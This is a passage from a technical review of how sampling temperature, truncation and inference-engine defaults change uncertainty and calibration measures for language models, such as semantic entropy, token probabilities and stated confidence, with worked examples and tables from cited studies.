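However, the samples can agree with each other but disagree with the greedy answer. Suppose the model's most probable full answer is "Sydney", with a probability of 0.3, and seven different wordings of "Canberra" have 0.1 each. If each wording starts with a different token, greedy decoding outputs Sydney. At $T=1$, about seven of ten samples will be Canberra. The semantic entropy is 0.61, lower than in the ten-answer example above, so the experiment assigns fairly high confidence to Sydney.

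Lin and colleagues separate two quantities that this design mixes up: uncertainty, which depends on the question and is the same whichever answer the user sees, and confidence, which applies to a particular answer. They found that confidence was the more reliable guide to whether a given response was right. In the example, the share of samples that agree with the greedy answer, Sydney, is 0.3, so confidence in that answer is correctly low.

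Another solution is to grade the answer that the samples favor. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two definitions in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with ten samples per question and shares based on counts. SQuAD questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The team chose the fitted temperature from data.

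| Dataset and graded answer | T=0.5 | T=1 | Fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, greedy | 0.833 | 0.755 | 0.849 |
| TriviaQA, largest group | 0.834 | 0.766 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions, greedy | 0.749 | 0.690 | 0.758 |
| Natural Questions, largest group | 0.749 | 0.693 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD, greedy | 0.653 | 0.590 | 0.707 |
| SQuAD, largest group | 0.666 | 0.569 | 0.780 |

Lamb and colleagues conclude that grading the largest group generally gives better discrimination. But the difference is small at the two fixed temperatures, and on SQuAD at $T=1$ it is reversed. Their marking is also more lenient for the largest group, because they draw up to four answers from it and count the group as correct if any one matches the reference. The mismatch is a flaw in the design, but on these short questions it changed the results much less than the temperature did.

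Grading the greedy answer makes a temperature sweep easier to interpret. That answer is the same at every sampling temperature, so any change in AUROC must come from the confidence signal. If the graded answer comes from the samples, the temperature changes the errors too. A higher temperature adds mistakes on questions the model can answer, and agreement detects these easily because the other samples contradict them. AUROC can therefore rise even if the signal gets no better at detecting the errors that were already there.

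This may have happened in Song and colleagues' sweep. One of the other signals they tested ranked answers worse than chance, and after their rescaling its squared error should depend almost entirely on the model's accuracy. The accuracy inferred from that error fell from about 75% at $T=0.3$ to 68% at $T=1.4$, which wouldn't happen with greedy answers. The margins of error are wide, so this is weak evidence.

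### Do post-trained models need higher temperatures?

The results may conflict because post-training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, so its samples need more randomness before they disagree. Kuhn and colleagues found that a low temperature worked best for base models, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, a post-trained assistant, did best at the highest temperature tested.

The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a model assigns probability 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.1 to a single alternative, all ten samples agree 88% of the time at $T=0.5$, 35% at $T=1$ and 6% at $T=2$. Only the higher temperatures reliably reveal the alternative, but they also cause more false alarms. If a right answer has probability 0.99, all ten samples agree 90% of the time at $T=1$ but 38% at $T=2$.

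Ye and colleagues' results fit the explanation. They tested eight instruction-tuned open-weight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. They graded the command each model produced with greedy decoding, and varied the temperature at which they drew the ten samples. The middle column combines the four kinds of solvable request. The last column gives the range over ten overlapping sets of requests, two of which include requests that no available command can satisfy.

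| Temperature | AUROC, solvable requests | Change from T=1, all sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.09 to −0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.74 | |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0 to +0.04 |
| 2.0 | 0.74 | −0.03 to +0.03 |
| 3.0 | 0.73 | −0.03 to +0.02 |

Lowering the temperature worsened results on every set, and raising it moderately improved them on most. But the two sets with unsatisfiable requests gained almost nothing at $T=1.5$. Those requests, which the model should have declined but didn't, are the closest cases to a question with no answer in the source.

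Drawing more samples is an alternative to raising the temperature. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, thirty samples at $T=1$ would all agree only 4% of the time. Ye and colleagues found that going from ten samples to thirty added 0.01 to 0.03 to the AUROC, and going to forty added nothing further. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave a similar gain without more samples. Semantic entropy then performed about as well as a simpler signal, the probability of the greedy answer.

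Lamb and colleagues' table counts against the explanation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a post-trained model, yet $T=0.5$ beat $T=1$ by 0.06 to 0.08 on all three datasets when the greedy answer was graded. The same model is one of the eight in the function-calling study, and it could be an exception there because that study's temperature results are averages. But a difference between the two tasks explains the conflict better.

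A command has to use the names and formats supplied in the prompt, which leaves the model few choices. Ye and colleagues found that the average token probability was 0.97 on these tasks and 0.71 on Natural Questions. Ten samples formed an average of 3.4 groups for commands and 6.4 for Natural Questions. Samples from post-trained models therefore already differed a great deal on Natural Questions at $T=1$, and a lower temperature could remove noise without hiding the real alternatives. For commands, the samples often repeated one answer. In one case, Qwen added an unwanted year to a command, and all the samples had the same meaning as the faulty original.

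So the sharpness of the distribution on a particular task seems to matter more than whether a model has had post-training. SQuAD doesn't fit this neatly, because its answers are in the supplied passage, which should make the model's distribution sharp, yet $T=0.5$ still did better than $T=1$. A direct test would run a base model and its post-trained version on the same questions over a range of temperatures, which none of these experiments did.

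Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found that temperature had opposite effects on two question sets. They tested three closed models and one open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B. Their temperature sweep used a trained classifier that combines agreement with token probabilities, so it is less direct evidence about agreement alone. On AmbigQA, which contains ambiguous questions, the classifier's AUROC peaked at 0.700 at $T=0.5$ and fell to 0.461 at $T=1.2$. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, it rose from 0.634 at $T=0.5$ to 0.706 at $T=1.2$.

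The share of HotpotQA questions with only one group of answers fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose. This explains the HotpotQA result, because agreement could provide information about more questions. On AmbigQA, the classifier did best at the temperature where the samples agreed most often. Disagreement is a poor sign of error there because several answers can be right. For example, the accepted answers to a question about the number of jurors in a criminal trial include 6, 7, 12 and 15, depending on the place. Extra randomness may have produced more of these legitimate differences.

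Each dataset had about 200 questions, so the HotpotQA gain of 0.07 could easily be chance. The AmbigQA drop is too large to dismiss as chance, although an AUROC below 0.5 suggests the classifier had become unstable. Pawar and colleagues conclude that more sampling randomness gives no consistent improvement and that developers should choose the temperature for each model and dataset.

### Fitting one temperature from data

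Lamb and colleagues replace trial and error with a calculation. They take a set of questions with known answers and choose the temperature $\tau$ that makes the tokens of those answers as probable as possible:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \; -\sum_t \log p_\tau(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the reference answer and $y_{<t}$ is the part before it. They also tried a variant of this loss that raises the reference token's probability where the model's top choice is right and flattens the distribution where it is wrong. At test time, the model draws its ten samples at the fitted temperature.

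The derivative rule for a single token implies that fitting lowers $\tau$ for reference tokens that are the model's first choice, and raises it for other reference tokens when it is too low. Fitting on the Australian question alone would give a $\tau$ of about 0.9, where Canberra's probability peaks. Over a whole dataset, a model that is often confidently wrong gets a higher temperature than one that is usually right.

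This calculation doesn't use meaning or agreement among samples, but the fitted temperature still beat 0.5 and 1 in every row of the table above. The gain over the better fixed temperature was 0.02 or less on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but on SQuAD it was 0.05 with greedy answers and 0.11 with the largest group. Across the three instruction-tuned models tested, fitting the temperature also brought confidence closer to actual accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the models had been poorly calibrated.

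Lamb and colleagues expected a single temperature to work better than more flexible corrections, and it mostly did. One of the flexible methods trains a small network to choose a different temperature for every token. On SQuAD, with the largest group graded, its AUROC was 0.579, compared with 0.780 for the single temperature. They argue that the network uses its flexibility on filler words, which are common in the reference answers but have little bearing on whether an answer is right.

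The method needs questions with known answers. The team fitted the temperature on some questions and tested it on others from the same dataset, so the method may help less when users ask different kinds of questions. The fitted temperature applies to the samples used to measure confidence, and the model can use a different temperature to write the answer that the user sees.

### Avoiding the choice of a temperature

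In 2025, Cecere and colleagues proposed Monte Carlo Temperature, which varies the temperature between samples instead of tuning it. They report that the method performs about as well as the best fixed temperature, which a developer could find only through a compute-intensive search for each model and dataset.

In the Australian example, drawing a third of the samples at each of $T=0.5$, 1 and 2 gives an entropy of 1.11, compared with 0.77, 1.09 and 1.29 when all the samples are drawn at just one of those temperatures. Mixing protects a developer from the worst choice of temperature, since some samples will always be drawn at a temperature high enough for their answers to differ. The samples drawn at the highest temperature still add noise, so a well-chosen single temperature should do at least as well on a familiar task.

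Rephrasing the question also makes samples differ. Song and colleagues' Inv-Entropy uses five answers to each of ten versions of a question, the original and nine paraphrases. It compares how similar the questions are with how similar their answers are, and uncertainty is high if similar questions lead to different answers. On TriviaQA, its AUROC stayed between 0.795 and 0.870 from $T=0.3$ to $T=1.4$. It was highest at $T=0.3$, where semantic entropy performed worst.

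This fits Kim and colleagues' advice to re-ask a question in different words at a low temperature. This approach requires generating fifty answers per question instead of ten, as well as writing the paraphrases.

### How truncation changes agreement

The sweeps above varied the temperature, not top-p or top-k, but truncation also changes how far samples can disagree. These are the entropies for the Australian example at $T=1$:

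| Rule | Answers left | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.09 |
| Min-p 0.15 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Top-p 0.8, or top-k 2 | 2 | 0.68 |
| p-less | 1 | 0 |

The model's distribution is the same in every row, so the differences in agreement come from the sampling rule. Under p-less sampling, for example, the model looks completely certain about this question. A threshold that separates doubtful answers from sound ones under one sampling rule will therefore be wrong under another.

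The standard settings for several current models include a top-p of 0.95, which can remove disagreement among samples where that warning would be most useful. If the leading token has a probability of 0.96, top-p keeps only that token. If the software applies top-p before temperature, no temperature can then make the samples differ at that step. If it applies temperature first, a high enough value lowers the leading token's probability below 0.95, and top-p keeps some alternatives.

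Truncation could also help by removing the noise that makes high temperatures useless. In the earlier example of a known answer and a guess, applying min-p at 0.1 before temperature removes all five alternatives to the known answer, because their probabilities are too small, and keeps all four alternatives to the guess. At $T=2$, the known answer then appears in 100% of samples and the leading guess in 38%, a gap of 62 points, compared with 28 without truncation. These figures are calculated from an invented example and depend on the cutoff removing the alternatives to the known answer but not those to the guess. A false answer with a probability of 0.95 would look just as certain as the true one.

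## Experiments on confidence read from one answer

Measuring agreement takes ten or more samples per question, and the result depends on the sampling temperature. Other signals need only the answer that the user sees, so they take much less computation. Most of them need not depend on the sampler, though careless logging can make them depend on it.

### Signals from a single answer

Sequence probability is the product of an answer's token probabilities. Mean token entropy instead averages the entropy of the model's whole distribution over the answer's $n$ tokens, where $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the answer before token $t$:

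$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_w p(w \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln p(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the model samples "Melbourne" in the Australian example, the sequence probability is only 0.10, which is a clear warning. The entropy is 1.09 whichever city the model names, so unlike sequence probability, it can't show that the model sampled an unlikely answer. It shows only that the model was unsure at that point.

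Stated confidence is the number a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It can be used even when the user can't see token probabilities.

Averaging over a long answer can hide one doubtful name among many predictable words. Qiao, Pan and colleagues designed *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) to find such words. Their method averages the token probabilities within each word, then averages each pair of neighboring words, and uses the lowest pair average as the answer's confidence. If the four words of "It is probably Sydney" have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.50, the pairs average 0.925, 0.94 and 0.74, so the answer's confidence is 0.74.

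For short answers, the first token may be enough. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, take the 100 most probable candidates for the first token of the answer, rescale their probabilities to sum to one, and compute

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

This gives 0.76 in the Australian example. Gabriel and Wang tested the method on greedy answers from three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. Its average AUROC was 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten samples and 0.700 for stated confidence. The lead over agreement was statistically significant in three of six combinations of model and dataset. They drew the samples at $T=0.7$ and top-p 0.95 without tuning those settings. A better temperature might have closed the gap, but their method would still generate one answer instead of eleven.

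### Probabilities before and after the sampler

Software can read token probabilities before the sampler changes them or afterwards. These are the two signals for the answer "Sydney", depending on where the software reads them:

| Point of reading | Probability of Sydney | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sampler | 0.50 | 1.09 |
| After T=0.5 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| After T=2 | 0.38 | 1.29 |
| After top-p 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
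| After greedy selection | 1.00 | 0 |

As with agreement among samples, the rows differ only in the sampler, so a logged value of 0.65 depends on the sampler as well as the model.

Reading confidence from the probabilities after the sampler has changed them can also change which answers look most doubtful. Suppose a model gives its answer to one question a probability of 0.50, with rivals at 0.45 and 0.05, and its answer to another question 0.45, with eleven rivals at 0.05 each. Before the sampler, the first answer looks safer. After scaling at $T=0.5$, the first has a probability of 0.55 and the second 0.88, because a low temperature does more to increase the probability of an answer with a large lead over its nearest rival. Truncation creates ties, since top-p at 0.95 raises every token with a probability of at least 0.95 to exactly 1, so an answer at 0.96 looks as certain as one at 0.9999.

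vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, now lets the user choose between "raw" and "processed" versions of both logits and log-probabilities, with raw as the default. According to the vLLM developers' notes, the processed values include the effects of temperature, top-k and top-p, and reinforcement learning may need them. An answer in the forum thread *How to get probs directly* describes post-sampling probabilities as a planned feature, so it probably predates this option.

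The llama.cpp server documentation once described the probabilities it returned as "given the sampling settings". In December 2024, Nguyen (2024) changed the server to return probabilities from before sampling and added an option, `post_sampling_probs`, to return those from after sampling. Logs from before and after that update may therefore not be comparable. Hugging Face Transformers can return both kinds, with the unprocessed values named "logits" and the processed ones named "scores".

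Greedy decoding doesn't always produce a logged probability of 1, because a program may pick the top token without rescaling the probabilities. According to older llama.cpp documentation, a negative temperature made the server decode greedily but still report the ordinary softmax probabilities. If a log doesn't show whether its probabilities were rescaled, a researcher can recover the raw values by rerunning the model over the stored text, as Agnimo and colleagues did.

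### Temperature as a correction

Temperature scaling, which is easy to confuse with setting the sampling temperature, adjusts a model's confidence after it has answered. A developer divides the stored logits by a temperature and recomputes the confidence, leaving the answer unchanged. The developer picks the temperature that best matches confidence to accuracy on questions with known answers.

Suppose a model chooses between two options, always gives its choice a probability of 0.9, and is right 75% of the time. Its odds are 9 to 1 but should be 3 to 1 to match its accuracy. Temperature raises the odds to the power $1/T$, so $T=2$ takes their square root and gives 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. The expected calibration error falls from 0.15 to zero.

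Sampling at $T=2$ would give the model's preferred option the same probability of 0.75, but the model would pick the other option a quarter of the time. Its accuracy would be $0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25$, or about 63%, instead of 75%. A temperature that corrects the model's confidence can therefore make its sampled answers less accurate.

In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found that their post-trained model seemed badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this. This suggests that much of the model's overconfidence was uniform enough for one temperature setting to correct. It was a closed model from 2022, so 2.5 shouldn't be assumed to suit current open-weight models.

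Temperature scaling doesn't separate confident errors from confident correct answers. On two-option questions, a correction of $T=2$ lowers the confidence of both from 0.99 to 0.91. Average confidence may then match accuracy, but the ranking of answers by confidence stays the same. With more options the ranking can change, as in the example with eleven rivals, but it won't necessarily improve.

### Deterministic decoders

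Some decoders involve no random sampling but still change which text the model writes. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) tested how well sequence probability and mean token entropy identified poor outputs from nine such decoders. It used Llama2-7B-Chat, Zephyr-7B and a post-trained version of Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, news summaries, German-to-English translation and code. It did not test temperature, top-p or top-k.

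They scored each signal by rejecting the most uncertain outputs first and tracking the quality of those that remained. A score of 100 matches an ideal ranking, which rejects the worst outputs first. A negative score is possible if better outputs get higher uncertainty. These are averages over the tasks and quality measures:

| Decoder | Llama 3, sequence probability | Llama 3, mean entropy | Zephyr, sequence probability | Zephyr, mean entropy |
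|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 22.4 | 30.5 | 26.8 |
| Contrastive search | 24.0 | 23.4 | 31.4 | 28.1 |
| Beam search | 14.0 | 4.2 | 26.5 | 22.5 |

Contrastive search penalizes candidate tokens that are too similar to the text so far. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that it helps because repetition makes a model overconfident, and contrastive search did produce the least repetition overall. But its lead over greedy decoding is only about one point. For Llama 2, the printed averages also slightly favor contrastive search, but they don't appear to match the individual scores, which put the two decoders about level on sequence probability. The decoders' ranking sometimes changed when the model had only supervised fine-tuning.

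Beam search's poor result may be partly due to errors in the scores the software returned. Beam search looks for highly probable text, so its negative log-probability should usually be close to that of greedy decoding or lower. For Llama 3's summaries, the recorded average was 352 with beam search and 9 with greedy decoding. The averages for another decoder, SLED, were negative, which is impossible for the negative logarithm of a probability. Hashimoto and colleagues instead attribute beam search's weakness to the distributions it manipulates. A fairer comparison would compute the probability of each decoder's finished text under the unmodified model.

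### One signal across sampling temperatures

Qiao and colleagues tested Lowest Span Confidence in 27 settings: three models, three temperatures and three random seeds, with 512 TriviaQA answers in each. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the seeds:

| Model | T=0.2 | T=0.7 | T=1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.794 | 0.808 | 0.820 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.666 | 0.686 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.829 | 0.838 | 0.859 |

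The signal did slightly better at higher temperatures, but its score depended much more on the model. It averaged 0.780 across all 27 settings, compared with 0.744 for the answer's lowest token probability. Almost all of that advantage came from Gemma, and the two methods were about equal on the other two models.

Detectors that use a model's internal activity also work better at higher temperatures. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, as links in a network. For each token, they subtract its attention to itself from the average attention it receives. The largest of these values, which are the eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian matrix, go into a classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong. On TriviaQA, this classifier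 and the simpler ones they compared it with all improved as the temperature rose.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, instead test how fragile an answer is. Their method has three steps:

1. It treats the model's own answer as correct and computes the gradient $g$, the direction in which training would adjust the last block of the network to make that answer more probable.
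2. It adds random noise to the numerical form of the question and computes the gradient again, giving $g'$.
3. It scores the answer by the size of $g$ and the change in direction:

$$S = \lVert g \rVert \,\bigl(1 - \cos(g, g')\bigr)$$

A high score suggests a hallucination. With Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.813 at $T=0.1$ to 0.850 at $T=1$, about as much as for Lowest Span Confidence. Liew and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the signal doesn't depend on decoding.

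### Why hot outputs are easier to check

Higher temperatures may have caused the rise by adding errors that were easy to detect, as they probably did in Song and colleagues' sweep. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and always gives its leading answer a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1. The leading answer is right on 60 questions, and both answers are wrong on the other 40. The confidence signal is the probability of the chosen answer before the sampling settings are applied.

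| Decoding | Right answers | Errors at 0.9 | Errors at 0.1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| T=1 | 54 | 36 | 10 | 0.61 |
| T=2 | 45 | 30 | 25 | 0.73 |

Sampling adds errors to which the model assigned a low probability, and the signal detects all of them. The AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.73 while accuracy falls from 60% to 45%. If the developer discards every answer with a probability of 0.1, 40% of the remaining answers are wrong in all three rows. The higher temperature makes the detector look useful, but the remaining answers are no more reliable. Mean token entropy would be the same for all 100 questions, so its AUROC would stay at 0.50.

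Binkowski and colleagues sampled equal numbers of right and wrong answers at each temperature, so the higher error rate doesn't distort the comparison. Errors may still be harder to detect at some temperatures than at others, and the researchers suggest that hallucinations at high temperatures may differ in kind. They also mention a possible effect of the softmax function. But for a fixed text, the sampling temperature changes neither the attention weights nor the raw token probabilities, so it can affect these signals only by changing the text that the model writes.

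To find out whether a detector works on errors that survive greedy decoding, researchers should test it on greedy answers or on questions where repeated samples agree. Liew and colleagues kept only questions on which five samples at $T=1$ had nearly the same meaning. Their signal reached an AUROC of 0.782 for Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, compared with 0.592 for semantic entropy. On Natural Questions, it scored 0.766, a negligible lead over the 0.761 for a version of semantic entropy that counts answers.

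Liew and colleagues' explanation for this success is less convincing. They argue that facts lie in flat regions of the model's training loss and persistent errors in sharp ones. Their proof assumes a small disturbance, but at the default setting the noise was about 14 times as large as Llama-3-8B's representation of the question. On TriviaQA, replacing the prompt with a blank one worked about as well as adding noise, with an AUROC of 0.815. The score may be useful even if it doesn't measure what the theory describes. Liew and colleagues also warn that it may flag rare facts, which may be as fragile in the model as its errors.

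Token probabilities are worse at detecting confident errors. Qiao and colleagues tested this on RAGTruth, a set of answers, summaries and other texts based on supplied material, in which people had marked the hallucinations. A cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of the sound responses caught 9.4% of the confident hallucinations, so it was no better than flagging responses at random. One missed response included instructions to bake eggs in an oven at 300 °F for 15 to 20 minutes, although the supplied passages gave no oven instructions.

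### Confidence in an answer and in a question

"How likely is this answer to be right?" and "How likely is the model to answer this question correctly?" have different answers once decoding is random. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, separate the two as response calibration and capability calibration. Response calibration compares confidence with the correctness of one answer, $C(x,y)$, which is 1 or 0. Capability calibration compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question:

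$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\,[\,C(x,y)\,]$$

The average is over all the answers the model might sample. In the Australian example at $T=1$, $\mu$ is 0.35, the probability of sampling "Canberra". A perfect response signal would give 0 to the answer "Sydney" and 1 to "Canberra", while a perfect capability signal would give 0.35 to both.

Yang and colleagues measure each kind of error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and its target. They prove that, for confidence scores $s_i$ on $N$ questions,

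$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i-\mu_i)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[(s_i-C(x_i,y))^2\bigr] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mu_i(1-\mu_i)$$

The last term is the variance in correctness caused by random sampling. With a confidence of 0.35 on the Australian question, the average response error is $0.35 \times 0.65^2 + 0.65 \times 0.35^2 = 0.2275$. The sampling variance, $0.35 \times 0.65$, is also 0.2275, so the capability error is zero. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs response confidence. Capability confidence is more useful for deciding whether to send a question to this model, or how many attempts to allow.

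Expected accuracy depends on both the model and its decoder. For the Australian question, it is 0.35 at $T=1$, 0.41 after top-p truncation at 0.8 and 0 under greedy decoding. A score that is perfectly calibrated at one setting can therefore be miscalibrated at another. Under greedy decoding, the two kinds of confidence have the same target.

Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from Olmo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They used each developer's recommended temperature, then half and a quarter of it. Average accuracy changed by at most about 1.2 percentage points. They conclude that expected accuracy is also broadly stable for individual questions, and on TriviaQA the questions did rank very similarly across temperatures.

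The largest shifts on single questions were still substantial. Lowering gpt-oss-20b's temperature from $T=1$ to $T=0.25$ raised its average accuracy on TriviaQA by only 0.6 points, but the root-mean-square change per question was about 14 points (a mean squared change of 0.0208). A small part of that change is noise from using 100 samples. Gains on some questions offset losses on others, as in Renze and Guven's results for GPT-3.5.

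### Stated confidence at different temperatures

Yang and colleagues also provide a rare test of stated confidence at several temperatures. They asked each model for the probability that it could answer a question, without showing it an answer. These are the capability Brier scores on TriviaQA, where lower is better:

| Model | Recommended T | Half | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.295 |
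| Qwen3-8B | 0.246 | 0.257 | 0.261 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.120 | 0.163 | 0.186 |

They describe the scores as close to those at the recommended temperatures. That is fair for Olmo and Qwen, but the error for gpt-oss-20b grew by more than half. Part of the increase would occur even if the model's stated confidence stayed the same, because lowering the temperature pushes expected accuracy toward 0 or 1, further from a moderate confidence. There is probably another cause too, since the errors of the other uncorrected signals for gpt-oss-20b rose by less than half as much. On MMLU and GSM8K, the changes were much smaller for all three models.

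A stated confidence is also sampled text, so decoding can change the number. Suppose a model asked for its confidence as a percentage gives "90" a probability of 0.5, "80" 0.3 and "60" 0.2. Greedy decoding always returns 90, while the average reply at $T=1$ is 81. With open weights, a developer can calculate that average from the token probabilities before the sampler acts. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Gabriel and Wang tested how top-p or top-k truncation affects stated confidence.

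The choice of model matters more than the temperature. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B had an expected accuracy of 3%, but its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.467, worse than the 0.311 for random numbers. A score of 0.467 corresponds to a typical gap of 68 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Yang and colleagues then corrected the stated confidence with isotonic regression, which uses questions with known answers to fit a mapping from confidence to accuracy that never decreases as confidence rises. This reduced the Brier score to 0.027. But a confidence of 3% on every question would have scored 0.030 at worst, so the correction may reflect little more than the fact that the model nearly always fails on this test. On TriviaQA, where the model was right 60% of the time, the same correction reduced the Brier score from 0.246 to 0.166.

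## Audits of benchmark settings, and how to control for them

Anyone comparing models or decoding methods has to pick settings for each, and those settings can change which one scores best. Researchers often leave some of them at the software's defaults, which vary between programs.

### Default settings

If a user doesn't set a temperature, the software supplies a default, which may come from a configuration file that the developer publishes with the model or from the inference engine, the program that runs the model. In July 2026, La Rosa found that the configuration file for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct set the temperature to 0.6, llama.cpp defaulted to 0.8, and the documentation for Mistral's instruct models suggested 0.15. Yang and colleagues ran their calibration tests of gpt-oss-20b at its recommended temperature of 1.0.

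Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, recorded what three engines do with three small models when the user specifies nothing:

| Engine and model | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Repetition penalty | Output limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, Llama 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 50 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Transformers, Gemma 3 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 | 1.0 | 20 |
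| Transformers, Qwen2.5 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 20 | 1.1 | 20 |
| vLLM, all three | 1.0 | 1.00 | off | 1.0 | 16 |
| Ollama, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 40 | 1.1 | none |
| Ollama, Gemma 3 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 | 1.1 | none |

Transformers takes its defaults from the developer's file, so they change with the model. In this experiment, vLLM used its own defaults for every model. An output limit of 16 or 20 tokens leaves room for a city's name but not for any reasoning.

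The defaults also affect confidence signals. With Llama's defaults, the entropy in the Australian example is 1.09 on vLLM and 0.65 on Transformers. On Ollama it is about 0.89, ignoring the repetition penalty and assuming that Ollama truncates before applying temperature, as llama.cpp does. A developer who moved the same model to another engine without setting these values would see agreement among samples change.

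A repetition penalty is meant to prevent loops, but it can also make a model less likely to copy the correct answer from a document. It lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, often including those in the prompt. A value of 1.0 has no effect. At 1.1, the usual version divides each repeated token's logit by 1.1 if it is positive. Suppose the correct date appears in a contract and has a logit of 20, while an invented date has a logit of 19. The penalty lowers the correct date's logit to 18.2, so greedy decoding outputs the invented date.

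### Settings in published benchmarks

Published evaluations also use different settings. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) lists those that developers of open-weight reasoning models used on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. DeepSeek ran its distilled R1 models at $T=0.6$ and top-p 0.95 and averaged 64 runs. OpenThinker-32B's developers used $T=0.7$, top-p 0.8 and five runs, and LIMO's used greedy decoding and a single run. Most developers allowed 32,768 tokens per answer, but the Oat-Zero models were limited to 3,000.

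Hallucination benchmarks often use a language model to grade the answers, which adds a second decoding step. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 after removing wrong labels and near-duplicates. The grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted.

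To find responses that were hard for the grader to classify, Haas and colleagues graded each one ten times at $T=2$ and read those whose grades varied most. One question was how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department. According to the response, the show doesn't give a number but makes clear that it was a long time. A grader could count that as a wrong answer or an abstention, and the choice changes the hallucination rate.

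Grading long answers takes more steps. In the HalluLens long-response task, which Agnimo and colleagues used, one model call splits the response into separate claims, and a judge (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in their experiment) checks the claims against Wikipedia passages. Each call has its own decoding settings.

An experiment on inference engines gives a rough estimate of the noise a grader adds. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran several benchmarks with twelve random seeds under greedy decoding. With Transformers as the inference engine, the reported mathematics, science and coding scores were the same for every seed. SimpleQA Verified scores still had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 points, probably because of the grader. This noise is small, but a study comparing two close settings should use the same grader model, version and grader settings for both.

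### How far settings move scores

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's average score by up to 15 percentage points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. The same model's average score also varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters.

Some of that movement is noise. One more right answer on AIME 2024 adds 3.3 points, and one model's scores had a standard deviation of 6 points between runs. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to 1.9 points. Even if temperature had no effect, the best of eleven such averages would typically be about 6 points above the worst. For five clusters, the expected gap is about 4 points.

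Hochlehnert and colleagues also report standard deviations between seeds of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because independent draws on 30 problems can't have a true standard deviation above about 9 points. Either way, a single run on such a small test is weak evidence of a model's accuracy. The developers of the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from extra training, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement when they repeated the evaluation under uniform conditions.

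Larger benchmarks still leave the choice between greedy decoding and sampling. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (a different team from the developers of Inv-Entropy), compared greedy decoding with the average of 16 to 128 runs at $T=1$ without truncation. These are some of their results:

| Model and benchmark | Greedy | T=1, average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, general knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 47.8% | 50.7% |
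| Yi-1.5-9B, general knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2-7B, arithmetic (GSM8K) | 83.5% | 72.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, arithmetic (GSM8K) | 82.9% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, code (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 31.8% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, code (HumanEval) | 55.5% | 36.4% |

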